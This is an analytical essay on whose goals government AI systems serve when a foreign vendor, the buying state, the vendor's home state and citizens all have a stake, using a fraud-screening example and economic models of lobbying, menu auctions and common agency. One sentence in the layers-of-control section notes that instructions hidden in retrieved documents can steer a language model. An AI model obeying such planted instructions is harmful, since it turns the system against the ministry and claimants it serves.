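# Whose objectives does an AI system serve when a foreign vendor, a host state and citizens all depend on it?

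## Who are the parties, and what would it mean for one system to serve them all?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen benefit claims, answer questions from the public and watch city streets. Many of them buy the system, or the model underneath it, from a foreign company, which often keeps running and updating it after the sale. Several parties then influence what the same software does, and they may want different things from it. A system serves one of these parties if its outputs tend to bring about what that party wants, which doesn't require the software to have loyalties.

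The arrangement is common even where governments advertise independence. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, tracks more than 170 national AI projects. Over three-fifths of them disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 percent since the index came out in April 2026. Some governments may have undisclosed partners, so the count of foreign involvement is best read as a minimum.

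### The four parties

The vendor is the company that builds the system and often hosts, updates or operates it. It wants revenue and renewed contracts, and usually to keep its methods secret. Vendors also know that governments worry about foreign control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes large American firms that adapt their products for government buyers around the world and now use the language of independence from foreign control in their sales material.

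The host state is the government that buys the system and uses it on its own territory. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives national interest, technological sovereignty and soft power as the main reasons states pursue AI of their own. The ministry that signs a particular contract probably has more modest aims, such as shorter queues or lower spending. The state can choose the supplier, write the terms, supply the data and change the law, but it often cannot see much of what it has bought. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of the forms on which vendors describe their products to American public agencies, cites earlier studies in which agencies lacked meaningful visibility into the AI they procured.

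The home state, the government whose law binds the vendor, may want exports, security and influence. The American AI Exports Program, which opened for applications in April 2026, offers federal support to groups of companies that sell bundled AI packages abroad. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (CNAS, 2026) says the program is meant to help the United States shape standards, markets and governance by supplying the world's AI infrastructure. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls foreign access to the most capable models a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, and points to an American export order of June 2026 after which one developer switched off two models worldwide. A February commentary from CNAS (2026) reports that many host states are hedging against the chance that Washington will change the rules, restrict access or use their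 dependence as leverage.

The last party is the citizens, meaning everyone the system affects, whether or not they use it or hold formal citizenship. They want correct decisions, some privacy, and a way to get mistakes fixed. In *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, the campaign group Privacy International asks on their behalf who controls these systems and whether public services are turning into private black boxes. Citizens can vote, complain, appeal or sue, but these actions put pressure on the host state and can change the software only through it. A benefit claimant, for example, has no vote on the vendor's board or in its home state's elections.

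None of the four parties is unified. A finance ministry and a welfare ministry can disagree about the same system, and so can claimants and taxpayers.

### Principals, agents and alignment

In economics, a principal is someone who wants a thing done and delegates it, and an agent is whoever acts for the principal. The agent may have aims or information of its own. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, carry these terms over to AI. They count something as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal, which lets in companies, governments and software without any claim about minds. They also stress that delegation only pays if the agent has some discretion, and that this same discretion does the damage when the agent's goals are off. (Where several principals separately try to influence one agent, economists speak of common agency.)

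Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what somebody wants. According to the glossary by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that somebody can be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that researchers still lack a good account of what goals, if any, today's systems have, and much of the work therefore uses a less demanding definition, that the AI behaves as intended. This definition doesn't specify whose intentions count.

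Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that "alignment" describes a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word should specify both. They find three uses in the research literature. A system may count as aligned because it does its task reliably, because it does not worsen undesirable social trends, or because it does not steer the world towards bad ends of its own. Work that helps with one can set back another. The first two matter most for a government system, and they conflict when a ministry asks for something harmful, because a more reliable system then does more harm.

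Korinek and Balwit's distinction between direct and social alignment is the most useful one for this subject. A system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever its effects on anyone else. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone affected. The gap between the two consists of externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor are compensated for them. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, and it makes politics more polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the model too narrow a goal. If he doesn't mind and keeps using it, direct alignment has succeeded and social alignment has failed, even though the model and its effects are the same.

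But in a footnote to their paper, they say they treat whoever creates, operates and controls a system as one "operator" for convenience, and concede that these could in principle be different entities, which would complicate things. In vendor-run state technology, these entities usually are different. A chatbot that refuses a question because the vendor's policy forbids the topic is directly aligned with the vendor, but may be failing the ministry that deployed it.

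The most demanding standard for serving everyone is that each party gets the behaviour it would have chosen alone, which is possible only when the parties agree. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) set a lower standard in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They treat alignment as a relation among the AI agent, its user, its developer and society, and say it fails when the system disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. This helps, but it fits a personal assistant better than a welfare office, where the user is a caseworker, the person with most at stake is not a user, and the government will tend to present its own wishes as society's. Korinek and Balwit's standard is weaker still. Because people disagree, and no voting rule reliably turns their separate rankings into one coherent ranking, they ask only that a system never contradict the choices on which a society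 broadly agrees. This leaves a system wide room to please some parties much more than others.

### The layers of control

What any party gets depends on which parts of the system it can reach. These parts form seven layers of control, listed below roughly in the order they come into play.

The developer first trains the model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, on very large amounts of data, and then refines its behaviour. Later tuning continues this on a smaller scale, with extra examples for a particular job or country. Much of localisation, the adaptation of a vendor's model to a country's language, law and norms, happens during this tuning. Different parties often do the training and the later tuning. In an August update, CNAS (2026) found that most national model projects with a disclosed base are tuned versions of foreign open-weight models, which anyone can download.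 Three-fifths of those foreign bases are American.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the deploying organisation gives a language model before any user speaks. It is easy to change, which also makes it a weak control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model receives the system prompt, the user's words and any retrieved documents as one undifferentiated sequence, which is why instructions hidden in a document can work. Local data are the records the host state feeds in, such as a benefits register. Decision thresholds turn a score into an action, such as stopping a payment when the score exceeds a set number.

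Updates replace the model or change its settings after launch, and access determines who may use the system and for how long. Both can undo work done at the other layers. A ministry may test a system for months and then find a different version running. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) classifies contract terms for public buyers, including approval of model updates, notice of changed behaviour and guarantees of stability for critical functions.

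Who holds each layer depends mostly on whether the vendor hosts the model.

| Layer | Vendor hosts a closed model | Host state runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Vendor | Vendor |
| Later tuning | Mostly vendor | Host state or its contractor |
| System prompt | Host state, within the vendor's usage rules | Host state |
| Local data | Host state, though the vendor decides what it logs | Host state |
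| Decision thresholds | Host state, unless it keeps the vendor's default | Host state |
| Updates | Vendor | Host state, from whatever the vendor releases |
| Access | Vendor, under the home state's law | Host state for its own copy; vendor and home state for later versions |

Citizens hold no layer in either column.

### One threshold, three preferences

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) lists ways a supplier can shape a state's decisions without formal authority, including use restrictions, version changes, possible withdrawal and limits on what the buyer can inspect. The paper is conceptual and concerns military systems, but its remark that this influence requires only ordinary commercial practice, not malign intent, applies well here too. When such a system treats people badly, the supplier may not have intended any harm.

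Suppose a ministry buys a system that scores 100,000 benefit claims for fraud, 2,000 of which are fraudulent. The ministry pays the vendor €5 for each alert and spends another €50 checking it. Each fraud it stops saves the ministry €1,000. The claimant waits for the money during the check. The only open question is how high a score should trigger an alert.

| Threshold | Alerts | Frauds caught | Honest claimants flagged | Vendor's fees | Ministry's net saving |
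|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | €10,000 | €890,000 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 1,600 | 8,400 | €50,000 | €1,050,000 |
| Low | 30,000 | 1,900 | 28,100 | €150,000 | €250,000 |

The vendor does best with the low threshold and the ministry with the middle one. Claimants want correct decisions, and the high threshold makes the fewest mistakes, even counting the frauds it misses. Everyone is honest and the software works as described, but nobody's accounts include the wait of the 8,400 people in the middle row, which makes it an externality in Korinek and Balwit's sense. A model that caught the same frauds with fewer false alerts would please both the ministry and the claimants, but the vendor would lose €5 for every false alert it removed.

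The same case shows three things people can mean by a system's objective. The first is the stated objective, which is what the ministry or vendor says the system is for, perhaps "protecting public money and paying the right people". The second is the contractual objective, which is what the contract rewards, measures and forbids. In this case, the contract rewards alerts. *The urban right to AI* (2026), on AI in public spaces, argues that contracts should spell out disallowed uses, such as using an evaluative tool to punish people without due process. For the fraud screen, an equivalent clause would forbid stopping payments on the basis of an alert alone.

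The revealed objective is the one that best explains what the system does, even if its documents describe a different one. Korinek and Balwit note that one can work out an agent's actions from its goals and also infer its goals from its actions. Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 600 more frauds and flags 7,400 more honest people. A system set at the middle threshold therefore behaves as if catching one more fraud were worth keeping about twelve honest claimants waiting. Claimants are subject to this trade-off even if nobody in the ministry believes in it, and somebody may just have left the default in place.

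### Failing on one axis and passing on the others

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) distinguishes three axes along which misalignment can arise. The objectives axis concerns whether the goal built into the system captures what the principal wants. The information axis concerns whether people can observe, understand and verify what the system does. The principals axis concerns whose goals count. Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on another.

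The fraud screen can fail on each of these separately. Suppose the developers trained it on past fraud findings, and inspectors had looked mostly in poor districts. The score would then reflect where inspectors looked. LaCroix makes the same criticism of predictive policing, where arrest records measure police activity better than they measure crime. This is a failure of objectives, and it could happen even if the code were open and the ministry, vendor and claimants all wanted the same thing.

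Even when the training data are sound and the goal is right, the ministry may lack the information it needs to judge the system. Suppose the vendor hosts the model and shows the ministry only alerts. The system may be working well, but nobody outside the company can tell, and if an update makes it worse, the ministry will find out late.

The middle row of the table differs from the other two. Even if the scores are accurate, the threshold is public and every figure is open to inspection, the system still trades the time of 8,400 honest people for the ministry's savings. It is aligned relative to the ministry but misaligned relative to those people. LaCroix holds that this is normal, because alignment is always relative to some principal and always a matter of degree.

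LaCroix acknowledges that the axes are harder to separate in practice than in theory, and notes that in predictive policing the communities most affected have the least access to correcting the model. The account also has no unit for measuring how bad a failure is, so it can only classify it. It is useful in practice because it helps match the repair to the fault. Cleaner data would help the claimants in the first version of the fraud screen, and an inspection right might help those in the second. Neither would help the people in the middle row, who would need a different threshold and therefore a say in who sets it.

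## What does theory predict when several parties can pay one decision-maker?

The vendor, the ministry and the claimants would all reward whoever sets the fraud screen's threshold for setting it in their favour. Economists' standard model of such situations, built with contractors and lobbyists in mind, comes from Bernheim and Whinston's *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986). In the model, a "payment" is any reward that a party can tie to the decision. The paper's examples range from restaurant tips to the lucrative industry job that a regulator takes after leaving government. For a company that runs a system for a ministry, the reward might be a fee, a renewed contract or just fewer complaints.

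### How a menu auction works

One decision-maker has to choose one action from a known list. Each interested party, or bidder, gains or loses a known amount from every action. The bidders simultaneously give the decision-maker their menus, each listing a payment of zero or more for every action. The decision-maker adds up the offers for each action, subtracts what that action costs it, and picks the action with the highest result. Every bidder then pays what it offered for that action, even if it preferred another.

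An equilibrium is a set of menus from which no bidder can gain by changing its own menu alone. A menu auction usually has many equilibria, and some are wasteful. Bernheim and Whinston show this with two bidders and an object that comes in two pieces. Bidder A values the first piece at 6, the second at 5 and the pair at 8. Bidder B's values are 5, 6 and 7. The best division gives each bidder its favourite piece, for a total value of 12. Suppose instead that each bids 7 for the whole object and nothing for the pieces. A gets the object, worth 8, so a third of the possible value is lost. Neither bidder can gain by changing its bids alone, because A has no reason to bid on one piece while B isn't bidding on the other. The seller has no reason to object, since it collects 7, as much as in any of the six equilibria that Bernheim and Whinston list.

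Each bidder gets the right piece when both use truthful schedules, though the seller then collects only 3. In a truthful schedule, the bidder sets a net gain it wants to keep and offers everything an action is worth to it above that amount, or nothing if the action is worth less. A bidder that wants to keep 2 offers 4 for an action worth 6 to it, 1 for an action worth 3, and nothing for an action worth 1.

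If all the bidders do this, their total offer for any action is at least their combined gains minus the fixed amounts they keep, and exactly that for the action the decision-maker chooses. The fixed amounts are the same for every action. So if another action had a larger joint surplus, meaning the bidders' combined gains minus the decision-maker's cost, the decision-maker could earn more by switching to it. Since the decision-maker has already chosen the action that earns it the most, that action must have the largest joint surplus.

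Bernheim and Whinston prove that, whatever the others offer, a bidder always has a truthful schedule among its best replies, so it loses nothing by using one. They also prove that if bidders can talk beforehand, even without binding promises, only the outcomes of truthful equilibria are stable. From any other outcome, some group of bidders could agree on a change that benefits them all and that none of them would then want to abandon. Talking beforehand is the main reason to expect truthful bidding here, because in the wasteful equilibrium both bidders are already making best replies, so neither can gain by changing its offer alone.

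### Three flagging rules

Suppose a contractor (the operator) runs a fraud screen and can set a narrow, middle or broad rule for flagging claims. The operator has no preference of its own among the rules. The gains from each rule, in arbitrary units, are as follows.

| Rule | Vendor | State | Citizens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Middle | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Broad | 6 | 7 | −4 | 9 |

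If all three parties bid truthfully, the middle rule wins, because 13 is the largest total. One set of offers that produces this result is:

| Rule | Vendor offers | State offers | Citizens offer | Operator receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Broad | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The operator gets 8 whichever rule it picks, and in equilibrium it picks the middle rule. Bernheim and Whinston treat such ties as a by-product of assuming that money is infinitely divisible. In practice, one of the parties would pay slightly more to break the tie. The vendor keeps 2 and the state keeps 3. The citizens keep nothing, because they pay 5 for a gain of 5.

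The citizens fare this badly because of what the vendor and the state could get without them. In a truthful equilibrium, each bidder pays at least as much as the other bidders lose by its presence. Without the citizens, the vendor and the state would get the broad rule, which is worth 13 to them together, while the middle rule is worth only 8. The citizens must therefore pay at least 5, which is everything they gain from the middle rule. They are still right to bid, since they would lose 4 under the broad rule. Other truthful equilibria split the remaining 5 differently between the vendor and the state, but in all of them the operator gets 8 and the citizens keep nothing.

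The example has wasteful equilibria too. Suppose nobody offers anything for the middle rule. The vendor and the state each offer 5 for the broad rule, and the citizens offer 10 for the narrow one, which is worth 12 more to them than the broad one. The narrow rule wins. No bidder can fix this alone, because buying the middle rule would take more than 10. The vendor ends with 1, the state with 2 and the citizens with −2, so all three do worse than under the truthful schedules above, while the operator collects 10 instead of 8. An operator could therefore gain by presenting the choice as strict or lenient and not mentioning the setting in between.

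So far, one unit of spending by any bidder has been worth the same to the operator. Bernheim and Whinston also consider bidders that can reward a decision-maker at little cost to themselves, as a vendor might if it can steer further contracts to the operator. The decision-maker then maximises the sum of the bidders' gains, each weighted by what one unit of that bidder's spending is worth to the decision-maker. If one unit of the vendor's spending is worth more than two and a third units to the operator, the operator chooses the broad rule even when the citizens bid.

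### When citizens cannot bid

If the citizens are excluded, the totals that determine the outcome become 3, 8 and 13. The broad rule then wins, the citizens lose 4, and the total for all three parties falls from 13 to 9.

The payments also almost disappear when the citizens are excluded from bidding. The vendor and the state both like the broad rule best, so neither has to outbid the other, and an operator with no preference of its own will choose it for a token sum. This fits Bernheim and Whinston's general result that the decision-maker's pay rises with the conflict between the bidders. An auditor looking for suspicious payments would find 8 units when the citizens could bid and almost nothing when they could not.

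The outcome is still efficient in the sense the theorem uses. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997) explain in *Common Agency and Coordination* that the result covers the active players (the bidders and the decision-maker), but people in the background can still suffer inefficient losses. Korinek and Balwit would call those losses externalities.

### A decision-maker that cares about citizens

Most officials, and probably most contractors, care at least somewhat about the public. *Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman 1992; journal version 1994) models trade policy set by politicians who care about voters' welfare as well as the contributions they collect. Industry lobbies offer contributions that depend on the tariffs the government sets. *Trade Wars and Trade Talks* (Grossman and Helpman 1995) writes the government's objective as total contributions plus *a* times public welfare. The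 government may value public welfare simply because prosperous voters are more likely to re-elect it. Grossman and Helpman assume that politicians won't take the time to hear small offers from people outside the lobbies, so those people can't bid and matter only as voters.

For the flagging rules, let the operator value one unit of citizens' welfare at λ units of payment. If only the vendor and the state bid, the operator ends up maximising their combined gains plus λ times the citizens' gain:

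- narrow: 3 + 8λ
- middle: 8 + 5λ
- broad: 13 − 4λ

The operator prefers the middle rule to the broad one once λ exceeds 5/9, and switches to the narrow rule once λ exceeds 5/3. So an operator that cares a little more than half as much about citizens as about its own income picks the same middle rule that citizens' bids would have bought. Citizens are better off by 5, because they get that rule without paying for it.

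The payments behave oddly as λ rises.

| λ | Rule chosen | Citizens' gain | Vendor and state pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Broad | −4 | 0 |
| 1/2 | Broad | −4 | 6 |
| 1 | Middle | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | Narrow | 8 | 0 |

An operator that cares about citizens would choose the narrow rule if nobody paid it, so the vendor and the state have to compensate it for departing from that rule. An operator with λ of 1/2 is expensive to corrupt but still corruptible, while one with λ of 0 will depart from the rule without payment. Because payments are zero in both the worst and the best outcomes for citizens, nobody can tell from payments alone how citizens fared.

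Grossman and Helpman's *a* differs slightly from λ. Their welfare term includes lobby members, so a lobby's gains are counted twice, once through its offers and once through public welfare. An unorganised person's weight relative to a lobby member's is therefore *a*/(1 + *a*), which is always below one. With this weighting, the middle rule wins only if *a* is above 5/4, and the narrow rule can never win. Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in *Protection for Sale*, used American trade barriers in 1983 to estimate that *a* was between 50 and 88. If *a* were that high, unorganised people would count almost as much as lobby members.

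Dixit and colleagues prove that a government which gives some weight to everyone will choose a Pareto-efficient policy even under pressure from lobbies, taking the contributions it receives as given. A policy is Pareto-efficient if no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because in the flagging example all three rules are Pareto-efficient if nobody compensates anybody, including the rule that leaves citizens worse off by 4.

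### A bidder from abroad

Joint surplus includes a bidder's full gain, wherever the bidder spends it. When the vendor is foreign, some of that surplus leaves the country, so the rule that maximises joint surplus may be a poor one for the host state.

The state and the citizens together gain 10 from the narrow rule, 10 from the middle rule and 3 from the broad one. If the vendor's gain from the broad rule rises from 6 to 11, that rule has the largest total, 14, and wins even if everyone bids, although it leaves the state and citizens 7 worse off than either other rule would. The vendor has to pay the operator at least that 7. If the operator is a local firm, the money stays in the country, though it doesn't reach the people whose claims were flagged. If the operator is another foreign company, the money leaves the country too.

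If the operator is foreign, even the efficient outcome in the original example leaves the host country no richer than when its citizens can't bid. Under the offers set out earlier, the vendor keeps 2 of the 13 units and the operator collects 8, which leaves 3 for the host country, all of it with the state. When the citizens can't bid and the broad rule wins, the host also ends up with 3, made up of 7 for the state and −4 for the citizens. The citizens' bids therefore spare them a loss of 4 at their own state's expense.

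How much of the surplus a government keeps depends on how many bidders want the same favour. Dixit and colleagues analyse a government that can hand out simple cash transfers and collects contributions in return. A single lobby that makes take-it-or-leave-it offers captures the whole surplus. With two or more lobbies, each bids a full dollar for every dollar of transfer, and the government captures the whole surplus. The lobbies keep some of the gain if the government can help them only through less efficient means, such as tariffs. By this logic, a host state with several possible vendors should do much better than a host state with one.

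Grossman and Helpman wrote that politicians often view foreign gifts as "tainted money", so their main analysis lets each lobby pay only its own government. That restriction fits campaign contributions better than software, because a foreign vendor with a service contract has a legitimate reason to exchange money and favours with the people who run the system.

Foreign influence can also help the host country. In *Foreign Lobbies and U.S. Trade Policy*, Gawande, Krishna and Robbins (2006) assemble new data on foreign political activity in the United States and question the usual presumption that foreign influence does harm. If a country would otherwise have trade barriers that reduce its welfare, foreign lobbying may lower them and leave the country better off. This requires only that foreign exporters and the country's consumers both want lower barriers.

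The flagging example can show the same effect. Suppose the vendor could face lawsuits in its home state over wrongful accusations, and these would wipe out its gain from the broad rule. If only the vendor and the state bid, the totals are now 3, 8 and 7. The middle rule wins, and the citizens gain 5 without having offered anything. The vendor pays the operator 2, which is what the state loses by giving up the broad rule. But the citizens would be relying on a foreign company's legal exposure, which could change without anyone consulting them.

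Home states can also apply pressure directly. *Foreign influence and welfare* (Antràs and Padró i Miquel, 2011) models two parties in each country that announce policies before an election. The foreign government sees the announcements and can then spend effort helping or discrediting the incumbent. Each party fears that the foreign government will back its opponent, so both shift their policies towards that government's interests. In the equilibrium the paper studies, both parties announce the same policy, which maximises their own country's welfare plus a weight times the foreign country's welfare. The weight is larger when the foreign government is better at exerting pressure, when its efforts move more votes, and when local politicians care more about winning office.

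Because the two parties end up offering the same thing, the foreign government has no favourite and spends nothing. Its influence comes entirely from the threat to spend. Influence can therefore be strong without any visible payments, as it can when the bidders agree among themselves.

Antràs and Padró i Miquel find that a country loses when a foreign government gains more power over it, but the world usually benefits because the country stops ignoring the harm its policies do abroad. Both countries can gain if each influences the other and the balance of power suits their sizes. When countries can also sign agreements, unequal influence can lower world welfare because the stronger country has less reason to make concessions. In this model, a host state that depends on foreign AI and has little to withhold in return seems to lose. But the model assumes that everyone within a country wants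 the same policy, so it can't represent a conflict between a ministry and its claimants.

### Known payoffs, kept promises and organised groups

Bernheim and Whinston's predictions depend on the bidders knowing one another's gains, an assumption that suits some cases far better than others. They defend it for construction, where firms have a good idea of their rivals' costs. But a benefit claimant whose payment is late may not know that a rule flagged the claim, let alone what a narrower rule would be worth. Citizens gain 9 units if the middle rule replaces the broad one, while the vendor and state together lose 5. If citizens notice less than five-ninths of their gain, they will bid too little and the broad rule will win.

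The bidders must also be able to promise payments for every possible action, and the decision-maker must believe them. Grossman and Helpman concede that contribution schedules are not formal contracts and that lobbies seldom announce them, but think it is enough for the government to know roughly which treatment earns which reward. Song (2008), in another paper called *Protection for Sale*, considers it unrealistic to assume that lobbies offer a full schedule, that they control the agenda completely and that there is no legislative process. The point about agendas also applies to procurement, where a ministry often chooses among the few configurations that a vendor has decided to sell, and the best rule may not be one of them. Bidders who tie promises to a rule must also be able to see which rule the operator actually applies, and common agency works differently when they can't.

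The assumption that the affected groups can bid is the one furthest from the facts of state AI. Bernheim and Whinston point out that a menu auction resembles a collection for a public project, where one would expect everybody to wait for somebody else to pay, and that bidders in a truthful equilibrium overcome this problem. But each bidder in their model, even one that represents a group, already acts as a single party. Suppose a unit in the flagging example is €100,000 and the citizens are 100,000 claimants. The middle rule is then worth €900,000 more to the claimants together than the broad one, but only €9 more to the average claimant, and few people would give up an evening for that. Grossman and Helpman take the list of organised groups as given, so their model cannot be used to explain which groups organise.

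In the simple model, a euro is also worth the same to everyone. Dixit and colleagues object that a decision-maker who simply adds up everyone's gains cannot care about inequality, which is a serious defect if one bidder is a software company and another is people waiting for rent money. In their model, the value of money depends on how much a party has. The equilibrium is still efficient for the players, but the decision-maker's action now depends on how the gains are distributed among them.

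### When the decision-maker knows more than the bidders

In all these models the bidders know what the decision-maker wants. Suppose instead that the vendor and the state, bidding together, know only that the operator's λ is equally likely to be 0 or 1/2. They could offer 6 for the broad rule, which either kind of operator would accept, and keep 7. If they offered almost nothing, they would get the broad rule half the time and the narrow rule otherwise, and keep about 8 on average. Their best menu offers 1.5 for the middle rule and 1.5 for the broad rule, and they keep 9 on average. The operator with λ of 0 picks the broad rule, which it would have chosen for nothing, and the operator with λ of 1/2 picks the middle rule. Had the bidders known that λ was 1/2, they would have bought the broad rule, so their ignorance helps the citizens here, though it need not in other cases.

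Martimort and Stole (2024), in *Menu Auctions Under Asymmetric Information*, work out the general case with several bidders. Each bidder lowers its offers to avoid overpaying a decision-maker who would have accepted less, and ignores how this affects the other bidders. Together they lower their offers too much, so the decision-maker's action no longer maximises joint surplus. With private information, moving gains from one bidder to another can also change the action even if the totals stay the same, which does not happen under full information.

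Two of their applications bear on vendors and states. In the first, a legislator with a hidden bias divides a fixed budget between two interest groups. The outcomes are more polarised than under full information, because each group makes less effort to win over legislators who lean the other way. In the second, a version of Grossman and Helpman's tariff model, only the government knows how it trades off welfare against contributions, so λ is in effect secret. Producers who lobby together then get higher tariffs than if they lobbied separately, whereas under full information lobbying together would make no difference. If the same holds for software, a vendor and its allies gain most from coordinating when they are unsure how much the operator cares about citizens.

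Analysing such games is hard because each principal's best menu depends on everyone else's. Feng (2026), in *Decomposing Common Agency*, splits the problem up for cases where each principal cares only about its own outcome and the agent's private characteristics. For every outcome that one principal might offer, Feng calculates the best result the agent could get by combining it with something from the other menus. This turns the principal's task into an ordinary single-principal problem, which economists have well-developed tools to analyse. The separate solutions form an equilibrium if the agent can choose between equally good options in a way that suits all the principals at once. Feng gives an example in which the agent can't, so we can't always assume the convenient tie-breaking in the flagging example.

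The method misses equilibria that depend on what Feng calls strategic shields, which are menu items that nobody chooses. The two offers of 4 for the broad rule play a similar part in the flagging example. Nobody pays them, but without them the citizens wouldn't have to pay 5 for the middle rule. An investigator with a complete record of the payments would not see why the citizens had paid so much.

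Feng's result suits a system whose parties care about separate things, such as a vendor that wants usage data and a ministry that wants shorter queues. In one of Feng's applications, one principal offers a short list of regimes and the other makes fine adjustments within each, much as a vendor might sell three service tiers and let a ministry tune the one it buys. A flagging rule is harder because it is a single decision that affects everyone. For shared decisions, Feng needs strong extra conditions on how the agent chooses. One condition is that adding an option to the menu never changes the agent's relative odds of choosing the existing options, which rational behaviour alone does not guarantee.

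## What changes when conduct is hard to observe and contracts have gaps?

Bidders in a menu auction can tie a payment to a particular action because they see which action the decision-maker takes. But a ministry that buys a fraud screen often sees only results, such as how many alerts the screen raised and how many were correct. It can't see whether the vendor's engineers spent their time checking the training data or working for another customer. A bad quarter might just mean fraudsters changed their methods.

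Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard, and the standard remedy is to pay for results that careful work makes more likely. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates it with a gold mine whose owner can't tell whether a worker digs hard. Hard digging yields a find worth $2,000 two times in three and one worth $500 otherwise. Slack digging reverses the odds. Without a bonus, the worker slacks and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard digging worth the effort and raises that expected profit to about $1,433.

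Part of the worker's pay still depends on luck. A worker who dislikes risk wants to be compensated for it, so a strong bonus costs the employer more than paying for the effort alone would.

### Several principals and one hidden choice

In *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston 1986), several principals pay an agent for results at the same time. The agent adds up their offers, as in the companion paper on menu auctions, but no principal can see the action it chooses.

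Together, the principals pay the agent the lowest total that would induce the action it ends up taking. Any one principal can make an offer that cancels out the others' offers and sets a new total, so if a lower total would induce the same action, one of them would already have switched to it.

But the action itself is usually the wrong one. With three principals, each in effect weighs a third of the gain from extra effort against the full cost of the stronger bonus needed to get it. Suppose a little more care from the vendor would be worth 12 to the three together, and the stronger bonus would cost 6. They would pay it if they acted as a group, but acting separately, each compares a gain of 4 with a cost of 6 and leaves the bonus unchanged.

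The principals escape this loss if the agent doesn't mind risk, has no preference among the actions, or already prefers what they jointly want. Outside those cases, Bernheim and Whinston show that separate principals generally do worse than united ones. They suggest that the principals make their offers to an intermediary who alone deals with the agent, or that an outsider pay the principals to act as a group. Both remedies fail if anyone can bypass the arrangement. For example, a central procurement office could act as the intermediary for several ministries, but this wouldn't work if the vendor's home state could deal with the vendor directly.

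The model also assumes that any principal can make the agent walk away by offering bad enough terms. A ministry can come close by cancelling the contract, and a home state by banning the export. Claimants can't do anything similar, so they count as principals in the model only if somebody with that power acts for them.

### How rivals weaken each other's bonuses

Dixit shows in *The Making of Economic Policy* that principals who set linear bonuses separately give an agent weaker incentives than they would if they set them together. *Incentives for Effort* (2009), a set of university lecture notes, derives the size of the loss.

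In the notes, each principal cares about one result, which equals the agent's effort on it plus random noise. The agent receives a fixed fee and a bonus for each unit of each result. It dislikes variation in its income, and its cost of effort rises with the square of effort. Let *k* be the agent's risk aversion times the variance of the noise times the effort-cost coefficient, and suppose each unit of a result is worth €1 to the principal who wants it. Principals acting together would offer a bonus of 1/(1 + *k*) euros per unit, which is 50 cents if *k* is 1. A bonus of a full euro would induce more effort, but the extra compensation for risk would exceed the net gain from that effort.

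Separate principals can attach terms to every result, including those that matter only to another principal. The agent's total bonus on one result, *s*, is the sum of all the principals' offers. Each principal's best offer is its own value for a unit of that result minus *ks*. The principal who wants the result therefore offers 1 − *ks*, and each of the others offers −*ks*, which is a penalty. The *n* offers add up to *s* = 1 − *nks*, so *s* = 1/(1 + *nk*).

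With *k* equal to 1, the amounts per unit of result are as follows, in rounded cents.

| Principals | Bonus from the one who wants the result | Penalty from each other principal | Agent's total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | none | 50 |
| 2 | 67 | 33 | 33 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 20 |

The penalties work as insurance, even though they look spiteful. If good luck raises the result, the agent earns a larger bonus from one principal and owes a larger penalty to another, so its income swings less. In return it accepts a smaller fixed fee, and the principal who imposed the penalty keeps the difference. The agent also works less on that result, but only the principal who wanted it loses from this. Few ministries would write such a penalty into a contract, but the notes also allow for rewards and punishments other than money. A finance ministry that complains about the hours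 a vendor spends on claimants' phone calls comes close to imposing one.

How much this matters for AI vendors depends on *k*. If *k* is only 0.1, going from one principal to three lowers the bonus from 91 cents to 77, and if the agent doesn't mind risk, rivalry has no effect. A company with hundreds of government customers is probably little affected by changes in one contract. The model better fits the manager of its local office, whose career may depend on that contract.

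The finding also depends on principals being able to see and reward one another's results. If they can't, the bonus returns to 1/(1 + *k*) even though they act separately. *Incentives for Effort* doubts that anyone can keep each principal's information separate in politics. Still, showing every performance figure to every party may weaken incentives.

With three rivals and *k* equal to 1, the agent does half as much work on each result as it would for a united principal. It is no richer in this model, because the principals cut the fixed fee until the agent only just accepts. Weak bonuses also let the agent act on its own preferences. Suppose a vendor would save 40 cents per unit of result by giving every country the same standard version. A bonus of 50 cents would persuade it to supply a proper national version, but a bonus of 25 cents would not. Weak bonuses can sometimes be better for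 citizens. If the ministry and everyone else who pays the vendor want more people flagged, claimants are better off when the vendor has little incentive to flag them.

### Effort follows the measure

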